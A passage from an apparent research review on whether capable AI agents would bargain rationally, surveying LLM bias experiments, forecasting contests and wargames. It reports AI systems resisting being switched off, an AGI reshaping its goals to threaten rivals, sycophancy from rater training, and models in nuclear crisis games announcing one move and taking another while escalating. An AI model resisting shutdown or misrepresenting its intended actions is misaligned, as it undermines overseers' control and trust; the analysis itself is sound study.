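The other route Clifton describes starts with a human bias. Negotiators often wrongly assume that whatever helps the other side must hurt their own. An AI system that infers people's wishes from their behaviour might conclude that they want the other side to lose, and then pursue that as a goal. The mistake would then have become one of the system's preferences, and a test for bias might not detect it.

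Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, suggest that robust AI systems could make fewer of the errors of judgment that worsen human conflicts, because they could take in more information, consider more outcomes and give calibrated estimates. But they also warn that advanced AI may bring harder cooperation problems, just as adults can stop children from fighting and still fight one another. They expect that greater ability will help agents that share a goal. Greater ability may not help rivals, because bargaining often fails when each side gains by hiding what it knows, and more capable agents would still have that incentive.

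### Is rationality the worst case?

Goldstein assumes that both sides play their best strategies, and calls this a "worst-case scenario" because war could happen even then. He is right that war doesn't require mistakes, but some mistakes prevent wars. The phrase obscures this, because it suggests that his assumption is the hardest case for anyone predicting war and that mistakes would only add to the danger.

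One of them is in his own account. People who believe that AI will always be docile may refuse to bargain with it, but they also have no reason to attack it before it grows stronger. In the earlier commitment problem, B has a reason to attack now because A will be stronger next year. If B doesn't see the change coming, it expects to do at least as well by waiting, so its mistake prevents the war, though B will regret the mistake later.

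Limited reasoning can also support cooperation. Suppose two players know that they will play 100 rounds of a game in which each can cooperate or betray the other, and betrayal always gives a higher score in a single round. Fully rational players will betray each other in the last round, since nobody can punish them afterwards. That leaves them nothing to lose by betraying in the 99th round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* cites a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that cooperation can be stable if the players are simple enough machines. Roughly, a machine that needs all its memory to keep cooperation going cannot also count the rounds.

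If Kahneman and Renshon are right that most biases favour hawkish choices, removing bias should usually make war less likely. Goldstein's claim would then be a reasonable rule of thumb, but with exceptions, because some biases could make war less likely than it would be between rational parties.

It also matters which side is biased. Goldstein's paper grew partly out of an exchange between Matthew Barnett and Wei Dai in the comments on Leong's forum post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024). Dai imagined an AI faction that estimated its chance of winning a war at 99 percent, while humans estimated theirs at 50 percent. Those estimates add up to 149 percent, so a deal would be possible only if the two sides' combined losses from war were at least 49 percent of the prize. Barnett replied that people are already irrational yet mostly at peace with one another,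 and asked why making one side more rational should make war more likely.

Barnett is right in a simple case. If two evenly matched human sides each overrate their chances of winning by 20 percentage points, their estimates add up to 140 percent. Replacing one side with a well-calibrated AI lowers the total to 120 percent. If the combined costs of fighting are 30 percent of the prize, the two human sides would fight, but a human side and the AI could make a deal.

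Dai answered that people have a long record of human wars to learn from but none of wars against AI, so their beliefs might be wildly wrong. If facing an AI raised the human error from 20 points to 50, the estimates would add up to 150 percent and the danger would be greater. Dai thought an even more likely cause of war was that people would have no assurance that a stronger AI would keep the peace later.

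Peace depends on the two sides agreeing about each side's odds of winning, even if both are wrong, so Goldstein recommends building AI systems that analyse information as people do. If people wrongly think they have a 90 percent chance of winning an even contest, a perfectly calibrated AI will put their chance at 50 percent, while an AI that shared their mistake would agree with them.

### The argument from elites

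Evidence about experienced leaders might seem to support the assumption that capable AI will be rational. The argument would go like this:

1. Experience and selection make political elites less biased than other people.
2. They do so by giving elites feedback on their decisions and making them compete for their positions.
3. Training gives AI systems far more feedback and competition than any politician gets.
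4. Capable AI agents will therefore be less biased than people.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have defended or attacked it in print in this form. Other writers reach the same conclusion without mentioning elites. *Rational Choice and Artificial Intelligence* (2017) holds that the assumption of rationality fits machines better than people, so an economy in which machines made half of the decisions would be half neoclassical and half behavioural. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Theories* (2017) suggests that AI will move decisions away from loss aversion and towards rational choice. Both papers predate today's language models, which developers train to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and complete tasks.

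Deep expertise can make people inflexible. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) draws on research on human experts and proposes that the sophistication that lets a language model analyse evidence well also leaves it open to influences other than evidence.

The experiments on politicians and officials give little support to the idea that elites are less biased than other people. A change of wording shifted legislators' answers about as much as citizens' answers, and national security officials were no better calibrated than online workers. This undermines the argument that capable AI agents would be less biased because experienced elites are. Capable agents might still be less biased, since AI training might reduce biases that political careers don't. For the same reason, bias in elites doesn't prove that capable AI agents will be biased. Either inference works only if AI agents resemble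 elites in whatever causes or reduces the bias.

Feedback and competition also have to be the right kind to reduce bias. Futures traders in Chicago got feedback all day and still showed more myopic loss aversion than students, and competition for prizes can favour people who overrate themselves. So what an AI system's training rewards matters more than how much training it gets.

### What training rewards

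Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it written by people. A model scores best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, so this training rewards calibration only about what people write. A model that perfectly predicted people's answers to the disease problem would reproduce the framing effect in full, because its answers would change with the wording as people's do.

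Later training can weaken what the model picked up from human text. But developers often reward the answers that human raters prefer, so training is somewhat like an election in that the system succeeds by pleasing an audience. Raters may share the bias in question or prefer an adviser who sounds sure. Hammond and colleagues note that human preferences may reinforce flattery in the same way.

Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The feedback is fast, plentiful and unambiguous, which Kahneman and Klein think people need to develop real skill. But marking answers right or wrong doesn't in itself discourage overconfidence. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right gets the same average mark whether it presents its answer as a guess or as a certainty. Under the Brier score, its average penalty would be 0.24 if it stated 60 percent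 confidence and 0.40 if it stated 100 percent.

There is no reliable way to grade an agent's decisions about war. Developers could let an agent play through thousands of simulated crises, but someone has to decide how the simulated enemy reacts to a threat, and experts disagree about that. If the designers wrongly believe that enemies usually back down, the agent will learn to make threats, and more practice will reinforce the error.

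An AI agent's skill at tasks with checkable answers might carry over to crises. Human expertise transfers poorly, but a language model has learned from writing on almost every subject, so a border dispute is less foreign to it than Gomoku is to a Go master. But learning from accounts of wars doesn't give the model feedback on its own decisions about war. Goldstein also points out that AI systems often behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training, which would include a war between people and AI.

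Hammond and colleagues describe competition among AI systems at two levels. Training adjusts a single system to improve its score, much as learning changes a person. Developers, customers and regulators then decide which systems to copy, replace or ban, which is closer to selection for office. The result can depend on the initial model as well as on the competition. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which successive generations of language models inherited successful strategies in a game of cooperation. Groups of Claude models cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. GPT-4 models began at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini models often fell below 60 percent. Those models are now old, but the experiment illustrates why knowing that an agent faced competition isn't enough to predict its disposition.

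According to *Intelligence Without Integrity*, the main difference between AI agents and political elites is that developers can retrain a biased model, but nobody can retrain a politician. A model's biases come from training objectives that developers could in principle change. They would first have to notice the bias and want to remove it, and they might not want to if customers liked a confident adviser.

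Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AGI could have reason to alter its own goals so that it bargains and threatens more effectively. If its rivals can see that it would prefer ruin to a bad deal, they may offer it a better one. That preference might look like irrational stubbornness to an observer, although the system would have chosen it for good reasons.

### No career to protect, and many copies

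An AI agent has no election to lose, so it lacks one of the reasons leaders have for continuing a losing campaign. But it might still persist with a hopeless task if developers rewarded it in training for finishing what it started.

An AI agent with nothing to lose can also be dangerous. The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war* argues that the human desire to survive makes diplomacy possible, and that AI lacks this instinct. In the bargaining model, a side that doesn't mind its own losses demands more. With even odds and losses of 10 on each side, A would hold out for 50 instead of accepting 40, which narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept from 40–60 to 50–60. Goldstein, however, thinks that AI systems with almost any goal will have reason to resist being switched off, since a system that isn't running can't pursue its goal. Such a system would have something to lose even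 without a survival instinct.

Unlike leaders, many AI agents may be copies of one another. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of underlying models to power many agents, so those agents would share the same flaws. Averaging advisers' estimates helps much less when their errors are similar. If five advisers each typically miss by 15 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average will typically be off by 15 × √(0.8 + 0.2/5), or nearly 14 points, compared with about 7 if their errors were independent. With a thousand such advisers, the average would still typically be off by just over 13 points.

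Two governments can still reach a peaceful settlement when they share an error about who would win a war. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, each would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the disputed stake by fighting, and both consult the same AI model. If the model overestimates A's chances by 15 points whoever asks, both governments will think A has a 65 percent chance of winning, and they can agree on any deal that gives A between 55 and 75 percent of the stake. If the model instead overestimates the chances of whichever side is consulting it by 15 points, perhaps because training has made it sycophantic, A will demand at least 55 percent and B will concede at most 45, so they can't make a deal.

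### Three rival comparisons

The comparison with elites depends on a capable AI agent being like an expert with more practice than any human could get. If that is right, errors should shrink as models improve, soonest where feedback is good. But human experts aren't perfectly rational. If AI agents follow the pattern that Hafner-Burton and colleagues expect of experienced people, they will become more strategic and less loss averse but may remain overconfident.

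Alternatively, a language model might imitate the ordinary people whose writing it learned from. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) uses models as stand-ins for human subjects in economic experiments. A better imitator should reproduce human errors more faithfully, so greater capability alone wouldn't remove them. Telling the model to answer as a foreign minister might change its opinions, but it shouldn't make the model much less prone to the framing effect, since ministers and voters seem about equally prone to it.

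AI agents might also make errors that people don't. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) predicts that today's models share human biases because they learned mostly from human data. It suggests that training on machine-generated text could weaken those biases but might introduce new ones. Psychological tests designed for people could miss these new biases.

| An AI agent as | Classic errors, such as framing | Effect of greater capability | Overconfidence in a crisis |
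|---|---|---|---|
| A super-expert | Weaker than in ordinary people | Errors shrink, soonest where feedback is good | May persist, because feedback on crises is poor |
| An imitator of ordinary people | About as strong as in people, and in the same direction | A closer match to human errors, unless later training removes them | About the same as in people |
| An agent with errors of its own | No fixed relation to the human pattern | Old errors may disappear and new ones appear | Could be higher or lower than in people |

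Suppose describing outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved shifts the public's choices by 35 points. The strongest models' choices should hardly shift if the models are super-experts, and should shift by about 35 points if they are imitators. If the models have errors of their own, they might ignore the change of wording but switch their answers when the order of the two programmes is reversed. To find such errors, researchers have to vary details that don't affect people's answers as well as those that do. They can also study longer tasks, as *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) does by giving agents identical data with different descriptions of what the numbers represent.

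Which comparison fits a model could depend on the task. The model might reason like an expert about a lottery with stated odds, where training has rewarded correct arithmetic, but imitate people when a government asks it whether a rival is bluffing.

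## Do more capable AI models make fewer of these errors?

More capable language models judge facts and odds better than their predecessors, but it is less clear that they make more rational choices. The evidence about choices is also dated, since the newest model in the main bias experiments is GPT-5.4. None of these experiments tested GPT-6 or Claude Fable, which were among the strongest public models by late 2026. Forecasting tournaments are more up to date, and the best AI systems in them now do about as well as the best human forecasters.

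### Better beliefs, more human preferences

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on sixteen questions that psychologists had devised to reveal human biases. The models were a large recent one, a smaller recent one and an older one from each of four developers. The large recent ones were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2023 or 2024. Each model answered each question 100 times, and the researchers classed an answer as human-like if it matched the irrational answer that most people give.

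Ten of the questions are about beliefs. In one, from a 1974 article by Tversky and Kahneman, a town has a large hospital with about 45 births a day and a small one with about 15. The question is which hospital has more days in a year when over 60 percent of the babies are boys. Most people say the two will have about the same number of such days. The answer is the small hospital, because percentages vary more in small samples. If boys and girls are equally likely, the small hospital will pass 60 percent on about 15 percent of days and the large one on about 7 percent. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly every time.

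The other six questions concern preferences. One has two scenarios:

- **Gain.** You have just received $1,000. You can take another $500 for certain, or toss a coin for another $1,000 or nothing.
- **Loss.** You have just received $2,000. You can give up $500 for certain, or toss a coin and lose either $1,000 or nothing.

In both scenarios the sure option leaves you with $1,500, and the coin toss leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, even though both scenarios were in the same prompt (which told the models to treat them separately). Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both.

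The same split appeared across the full set of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, compared with five for the smaller version and two for the older one. On preferences, Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six questions, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2.

The researchers used only six questions, and their measure of size is a poor guide to capability. For example, they treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, but GPT-4o scores higher in their own table on a standard test of knowledge. Also, 100 answers from one model mostly show that it responds consistently to that particular wording, so they aren't comparable to answers from 100 people.

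In another experiment with the same two models, the bigger one did worse even though the problem had a right answer. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) had models decide how much stock to order before they knew the demand. A shop that pays $3 for an item and sells it for $12 should order enough to meet demand 75 percent of the time, but people usually order too little when margins are high and too much when they are low. GPT-4's orders were up to 70 percent further from the best order than people's, while GPT-4o's were close to it. The errors persisted even when the researchers supplied the formula for the best order.

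### A test of 45 models

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested eight biases in 45 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. They collected more than 2.8 million answers to variations on 220 scenarios. Depending on the model, 17.8 to 57.3 percent of answers were consistent with a bias.

Larger models tended to resist bias better, but the paper is unclear about how much. According to its abstract, having more than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) can reduce bias in 39.5 percent of cases, but its introduction gives 39.5 percent as the largest reduction in bias. If the abstract is right, greater size didn't help in most cases. More detailed prompts reduced most biases, by up to 14.9 percent, but worsened the tendency to blame people's character for what their circumstances caused.

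The percentages of biased answers are also hard to interpret. One of the paper's examples offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11 percent mortality rate and one with an 83 percent success rate. The first is better, since 89 percent of that surgeon's patients survive. A model that answered at random would choose the second surgeon half the time and look 50 percent biased, even though the wording had no effect on its answers.

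### Framing in models that answer at once

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, avoided this problem in November 2026 by testing both wordings of four scenarios modelled on the Asian disease problem. All six models were from earlier generations, and they answered without a separate thinking step. In some runs they could first read up to four cards with further details about the options. The table shows how many percentage points less often each model chose the safe option when the wording described losses instead of gains:

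| | No cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 32 |

Legislators who answered the disease problem shifted their choices by 39 points. Without cards, five of the six models shifted theirs at least as much.

The cards seem to have helped most of the models, but perhaps because most of the added details counted against the gamble, rather than because the models relied less on the wording. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time when the wording described gains, so anything that made the gamble look worse would have narrowed the gap between the gain and loss wordings.

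### Does thinking longer help?

Many newer systems are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models on risky choices and found that the reasoning models behaved almost rationally. The order of the options and whether outcomes were described as gains or losses had little effect on their answers, but ordinary conversational models were sensitive to both. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was an important cause of the difference. One would expect this if plentiful feedback on checkable problems makes a model good at choices with stated odds.

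The advantage may not extend to less mathematical decisions. In October 2026, Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management decisions, with and without a feature that should have been irrelevant. The models came from four families and included GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The bias score is

*s* = *k* × (*μ*<sub>T</sub> − *μ*<sub>C</sub>) / (*n* − 1),

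where *μ*<sub>T</sub> and *μ*<sub>C</sub> are the average answers with and without the irrelevant feature, *n* is the number of options on the scale, and *k* is 1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. Suppose an irrelevant number in the question moves a model's average answer from option 5 to option 6.6 on an 11-option scale. The score is then 1.6/10 = 0.16. That was about the average for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number one has just seen.

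The reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts in any of the four families. Bias also didn't reliably shrink as a model wrote more before answering. But Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620 tokens (words or pieces of words), and GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 whatever limit Kraishan set. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about systems that reason at much greater length.

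Of the six biases, only anchoring clearly ran in the same direction as in humans. Framing ran the opposite way, with an average score of −0.34, so the models overreacted to the wording rather than ignoring it. This conflicts with Ge and colleagues' finding that reasoning models were insensitive to framing. The tasks may explain the difference, since Kraishan used management decisions and had only five framing items. Loss aversion also appeared to be reversed, but this may not be an error. Kraishan points out that a system that maximised its average payoff would answer the same way.

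### Estimating the odds well and choosing badly

A model can judge a situation accurately and still recommend the wrong action. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) tested eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, in an investment game. In each round, the model chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10 each round, and a bad one had a 25% chance. The model didn't know whether the stock was good or bad, but it saw the stock's payoff after each round.

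A good stock is worth $5 a round on average and a bad one −$5. If *q* is the chance that the stock is good, its average value is 5*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 5, which exceeds the bond's $3 only when *q* is above 80 percent. Suppose the two kinds are equally likely at first. After one $10 payoff, the odds that the stock is good are 3 to 1, or 75 percent, and the bond is still better. After two, the odds are 9 to 1, or 90 percent, and the stock is better.

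The models' stated probabilities stayed close to these correct values. Before each choice, Zheng showed them a picture and asked what it brought to mind, after telling them it was unrelated to the investment. The models were about 17 percentage points more likely to buy the stock after a cheerful picture than after a gloomy one. The pictures barely changed the stated probabilities, so the models would have earned significantly more by following their own estimates. GPT-5 models were less affected than older ones.

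The separation between beliefs and choices wasn't perfect, since the picture also influenced the model's probability estimate when Zheng asked for it immediately afterward. Still, the main result shows a risk for governments that take advice from such a model. Officials could check its forecasts for years, find them accurate, and miss that its recommendations depended on something irrelevant in the briefing.

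### Can AI forecast as well as experts?

Language models are mediocre forecasters without access to news. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and allowed no searches. On questions that closed after June 2025, four Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.6, had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). A forecaster who gave every question the same probability, the overall share of events that happened, would have scored 0.216.

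Newer Claude models did no better than older ones, even though some of them may have seen some of the answers in training. The paper lists January 2026 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data, which is late enough that the data could have included some answers. On geopolitics, Opus 4.1 scored an excellent 0.102, while the newer Opus 4.6 scored a poor 0.229. But there were only 34 geopolitics questions, so five or so confident mistakes could account for the whole difference.

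Systems that can search for news and combine several forecasts do far better. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, cites a live test in which one system's Brier score was 3.6 times worse without search. Metaculus runs contests in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professionals beat a team of the best AI systems by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead had fallen to 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. The four best individual forecasters were still human.

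Results from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, are similar but more controversial. Two reports from the Forecasting Research Institute track the change. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017 Brier points, about a year of progress at the rate models were then improving. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

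The institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with superforecasters' past performance, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. Dominus (2026) argues in *The Copier Line* that a system can score well by staying close to the current market price, which entrants can see on many questions. No entrant, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price. The Metaculus result avoids Good Judgment's objection because people and machines forecast in the same season.

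The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says they are now close, and notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest that August. He works with an AI forecasting company.

AI systems have also had room to improve their calibration. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple statistical correction improved the Brier scores of Metaculus's AI entrants by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Li and colleagues also cite a study by Nel (2025) in which frontier models were systematically overconfident on 300 market questions. Comparing these results with those of the national security officials in Friedman's survey would be misleading, because the officials answered different questions and couldn't look anything up.

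Decisions about war depend on a harder kind of forecast, the conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if a government takes a certain action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI matches or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. They are also hard to score. The bargaining range, for example, depends on estimates of who would win a war. If a system gives A a 70 percent chance of winning and the two sides settle, nobody finds out whether the estimate was right.

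### Where the biases come from

Developers can add or remove biases at more than one stage of training. Chandramouli and Gernand cite Hagendorff and colleagues (2023), who found that intuitive errors on certain puzzles became more common as models grew larger, then mostly disappeared in later chat models. This fits the view that language models imitate human errors and that later training can remove them.

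Later training can also introduce biases. Kraishan cites an experiment by Itzhak and colleagues (2024) in which training models to follow instructions created biases that the original models lacked. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), the same researchers swapped instruction data between models to see which stage of training affected biases more. Models with the same initial training had more similar biases than models that shared only the instruction data.

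Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human raters' preferences made advanced models' choices more human-like, but they didn't test this. Zheng's experiment gives more direct evidence that later training affects choices. He trained copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented financial news, either good or bad. The copy trained on good news bought the stock 59 percent of the time, and the copy trained on bad news bought it 34 percent of the time. Even training on restaurant reviews made a difference, with purchase rates of 51 percent after favourable reviews and 42 percent after unfavourable ones.

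### Can instructions make a model rational?

Telling a model to be rational helps a little. When Bini and colleagues asked their models to answer as a rational investor who maximises expected utility, the share of rational answers rose by about 4 percentage points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help further on the three questions where they tried it. Adding a summary of prospect theory and telling the models to avoid the mistakes it described lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points. The researchers attribute this drop to information overload, but the summary may also have led the models to imitate how people usually answer.

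Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBias* that the effect of instructions against a bias depends on the bias. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, which chose the first option in opinion questions 77 to 79 percent of the time, about twice as often as expected by chance. Instructions against this habit improved the researchers' measure of it by about 40 points. For errors of judgment, such as anchoring and sunk costs, the instructions reduced accuracy by about 4 points.

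They also altered the models' internal activity directly, which reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent. Llama lost almost none of its other abilities, but Qwen's scores on general tests fell by up to 19 points when the researchers targeted errors of judgment. This method requires access to the model's inner workings, so a government that rents a model from a developer usually couldn't use it.

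A narrower instruction may be safer than a general warning. Kraishan told models to restate every number in the question before answering, and anchoring fell on all five items that tested it, but the reduction was small and just short of statistical significance.

### Memory, wording and imitation

Famous problems make poor tests because they may be in a model's training data. Many textbooks include the solution to the hospital question, so a correct answer might show only that the model has memorized it. Memorization can also make a model look more biased. Textbooks give the correct answer to puzzles about probability, but for puzzles about preferences they mostly report what people chose. A model that had memorized them would therefore seem rational in its answers about beliefs and human-like in its answers about preferences, which is the pattern Bini and colleagues found.

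But memory can't explain all of their result, because they also had models forecast randomly generated series of numbers, which no textbook contains. People usually expect recent highs and lows to last longer than they do. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly avoided this error when forecasting one step ahead, but made it when forecasting five steps ahead. Smaller models from the same families made it even at one step. Real forecasting contests guard against memorisation even better because, as Epoch AI points out about ForecastBench, a model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that hasn't happened.

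Small changes in wording can also affect the results. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided to treat a framing gap below 10 points as negligible. GPT-4.1 met this standard only with four cards when they used their original wording, but with just two when they included paraphrases. A researcher who tried a single version could have reached either conclusion. The strong preference for first options has a similar effect, since it can make a model look cautious or reckless depending on the order of the answers.

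Researchers also need to distinguish a model that is biased from one that is predicting what biased people will do. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people make decisions through a chatbot, then asked models to predict each person's choices. The predictions reproduced the people's framing effects and preference for the status quo, as accurate predictions should. Models from the GPT-4 family reproduced these biases better than GPT-5, so newer models aren't always better at imitating people. Bias and prediction are harder to tell apart when a prompt asks a model to answer as a foreign minister, because the model might reasonably take this as a request to reproduce a minister's mistakes.

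### What would count as rational for a model?

Whether a choice is irrational depends on what the chooser wants, and nobody knows what a language model prefers, or whether it prefers anything.

Researchers often fill the gap with assumptions. In one example, Knipper and colleagues offer a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble worth 150 on average, and they treat taking the sure coins as a bias, although a cautious person could sensibly take them. In the coin-toss question, Bini and colleagues count only choosing the sure option in both scenarios as rational, although a model that gambled both times would be just as consistent. They also count avoiding bets with unknown odds as irrational, and all four of their large models avoided these bets every time. Doing so breaks the rules of expected utility, but someone who suspects that the other side has set the odds may have a good reason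 to avoid such a bet.

A researcher can test whether a model's choices are consistent without knowing its preferences, but a consistent model could still take reckless risks. When a model acts for someone else, it makes more sense to test how well its choices serve that person's aims. The models in Zheng's experiment clearly fell short of this standard, because an investor who wanted to earn as much as possible would have done better by acting on the models' probability estimates than by following their choices. A government could apply the same test, but it would first have to specify how much risk it would accept.

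The rationalist theory of war assumes that each side has a lowest deal it will accept, but an agent that is sensitive to wording may not have a single such minimum. Suppose an AI agent negotiates for A over the territory worth 100, and B will concede up to 60. If the agent accepts as little as 40 when the offer describes the land A keeps, but demands at least 65 when it describes the land A gives up, the bargaining range is 40–60 under the first description and empty under the second, even though the odds and costs of war are the same.

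## How do AI agents behave in simulated crises, compared with human experts?

Standard tests of bias use questions about lotteries, investments and imaginary epidemics. Wargames are closer to the decisions that lead to war, but they seldom have a right answer, so it helps to compare the models with people playing the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which simulated teams of six players in the same crisis. Those models are long out of date, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with newer ones.

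### Experts and models in the Taiwan Strait

Each team advised the American president during a fictional standoff between a US carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. On the first move, teams recommended a response and set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties. On the second move, teams responded to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

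Lamparth and colleagues recorded which of 21 actions each team chose. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10, and GPT-4o only 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. Even these matches are approximate, because with 48 expert teams and 80 simulated ones, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more.

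On the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the new weapon, but only for automated targeting. Among teams that started with restraint, 65 percent of expert teams and 73 to 86 percent of simulated teams took aggressive action on the second move.

The models chose more aggressive actions overall when they first wrote out a discussion among the team's members. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, but tended to make GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts.

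The discussions were poor. Simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions emphasised that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Changing the players' ages, genders and professions did not significantly affect the actions chosen, and neither did describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. One reason may be that a single model wrote all six players' parts. Researchers could not have used these models to learn how hawkish and dovish cabinets would differ.

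The designers deliberately gave the game no best choice, so the differences don't show that either group was biased. Later studies used newer models, but most didn't include experts. For example, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports 3,604 games in which eight models bargained over Greenland, but no games between people.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) is the most detailed study of newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

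Each turn, both players simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a score from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Whoever chose the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores. A lead of five points won the game outright. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, whoever held more territory after 12 to 20 turns won.

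Before acting, each model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next action. It then announced its own next action, but could take a different one. Payne also added accidents by giving each action at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 percent chance of escalating by one to three steps. Only the model that took the action was told that the escalation was unintended.

Payne scored a forecast by its distance from the opponent's actual move. If a model expected all-out conventional war (100) and the opponent carried out a nuclear demonstration (250), the error was 150 points. The steps between moves are much wider at the nuclear end of the scale, so the average errors mostly reflect mistakes about nuclear moves. Payne counted any forecast within 50 points as accurate, even if a model expected military exercises (40) and the opponent launched a full-scale assault (80). The models gave their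 confidence only as high, medium or low, so the games provide little evidence about their calibration.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games reaching 450 (tactical nuclear strike) or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games reaching 850 (threat to destroy cities) or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
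| Games reaching 1,000 (full nuclear war) | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 149 | 97 |
| Opponent's average move minus forecast | −6 | −55 | +43 |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 50% | 75% |

At least one side reached 450 in 95 percent of the games. This widely shared figure overstates how quick AI is to use nuclear weapons, because threatening to destroy cities scores 850, so a game could count towards the 95 percent without anyone firing a nuclear weapon. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, adds that accidents could only make a move more aggressive. They happened 46 times and caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars, out of three in total. The post also notes that actions at 450 or above made up at most 11 percent of any model's choices.

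### Which of these moves were mistakes?

GPT-5.2's forecasts are the best evidence of bias because they can be checked against its opponents' actual moves. Those moves were on average 43 points more aggressive than it predicted, and it kept predicting restraint even as contrary evidence built up. Accidents may explain a little of this, since they made opponents' moves more aggressive, but Claude's average error was close to zero even though its opponents had accidents too. Gemini predicted more aggression than it met. If all three models had absorbed the same bias from human writing, they should have erred in the same direction.

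Theorists of war usually worry about overoptimism because it makes leaders demand too much. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was optimistic but restrained, and it lost to rivals who took advantage.

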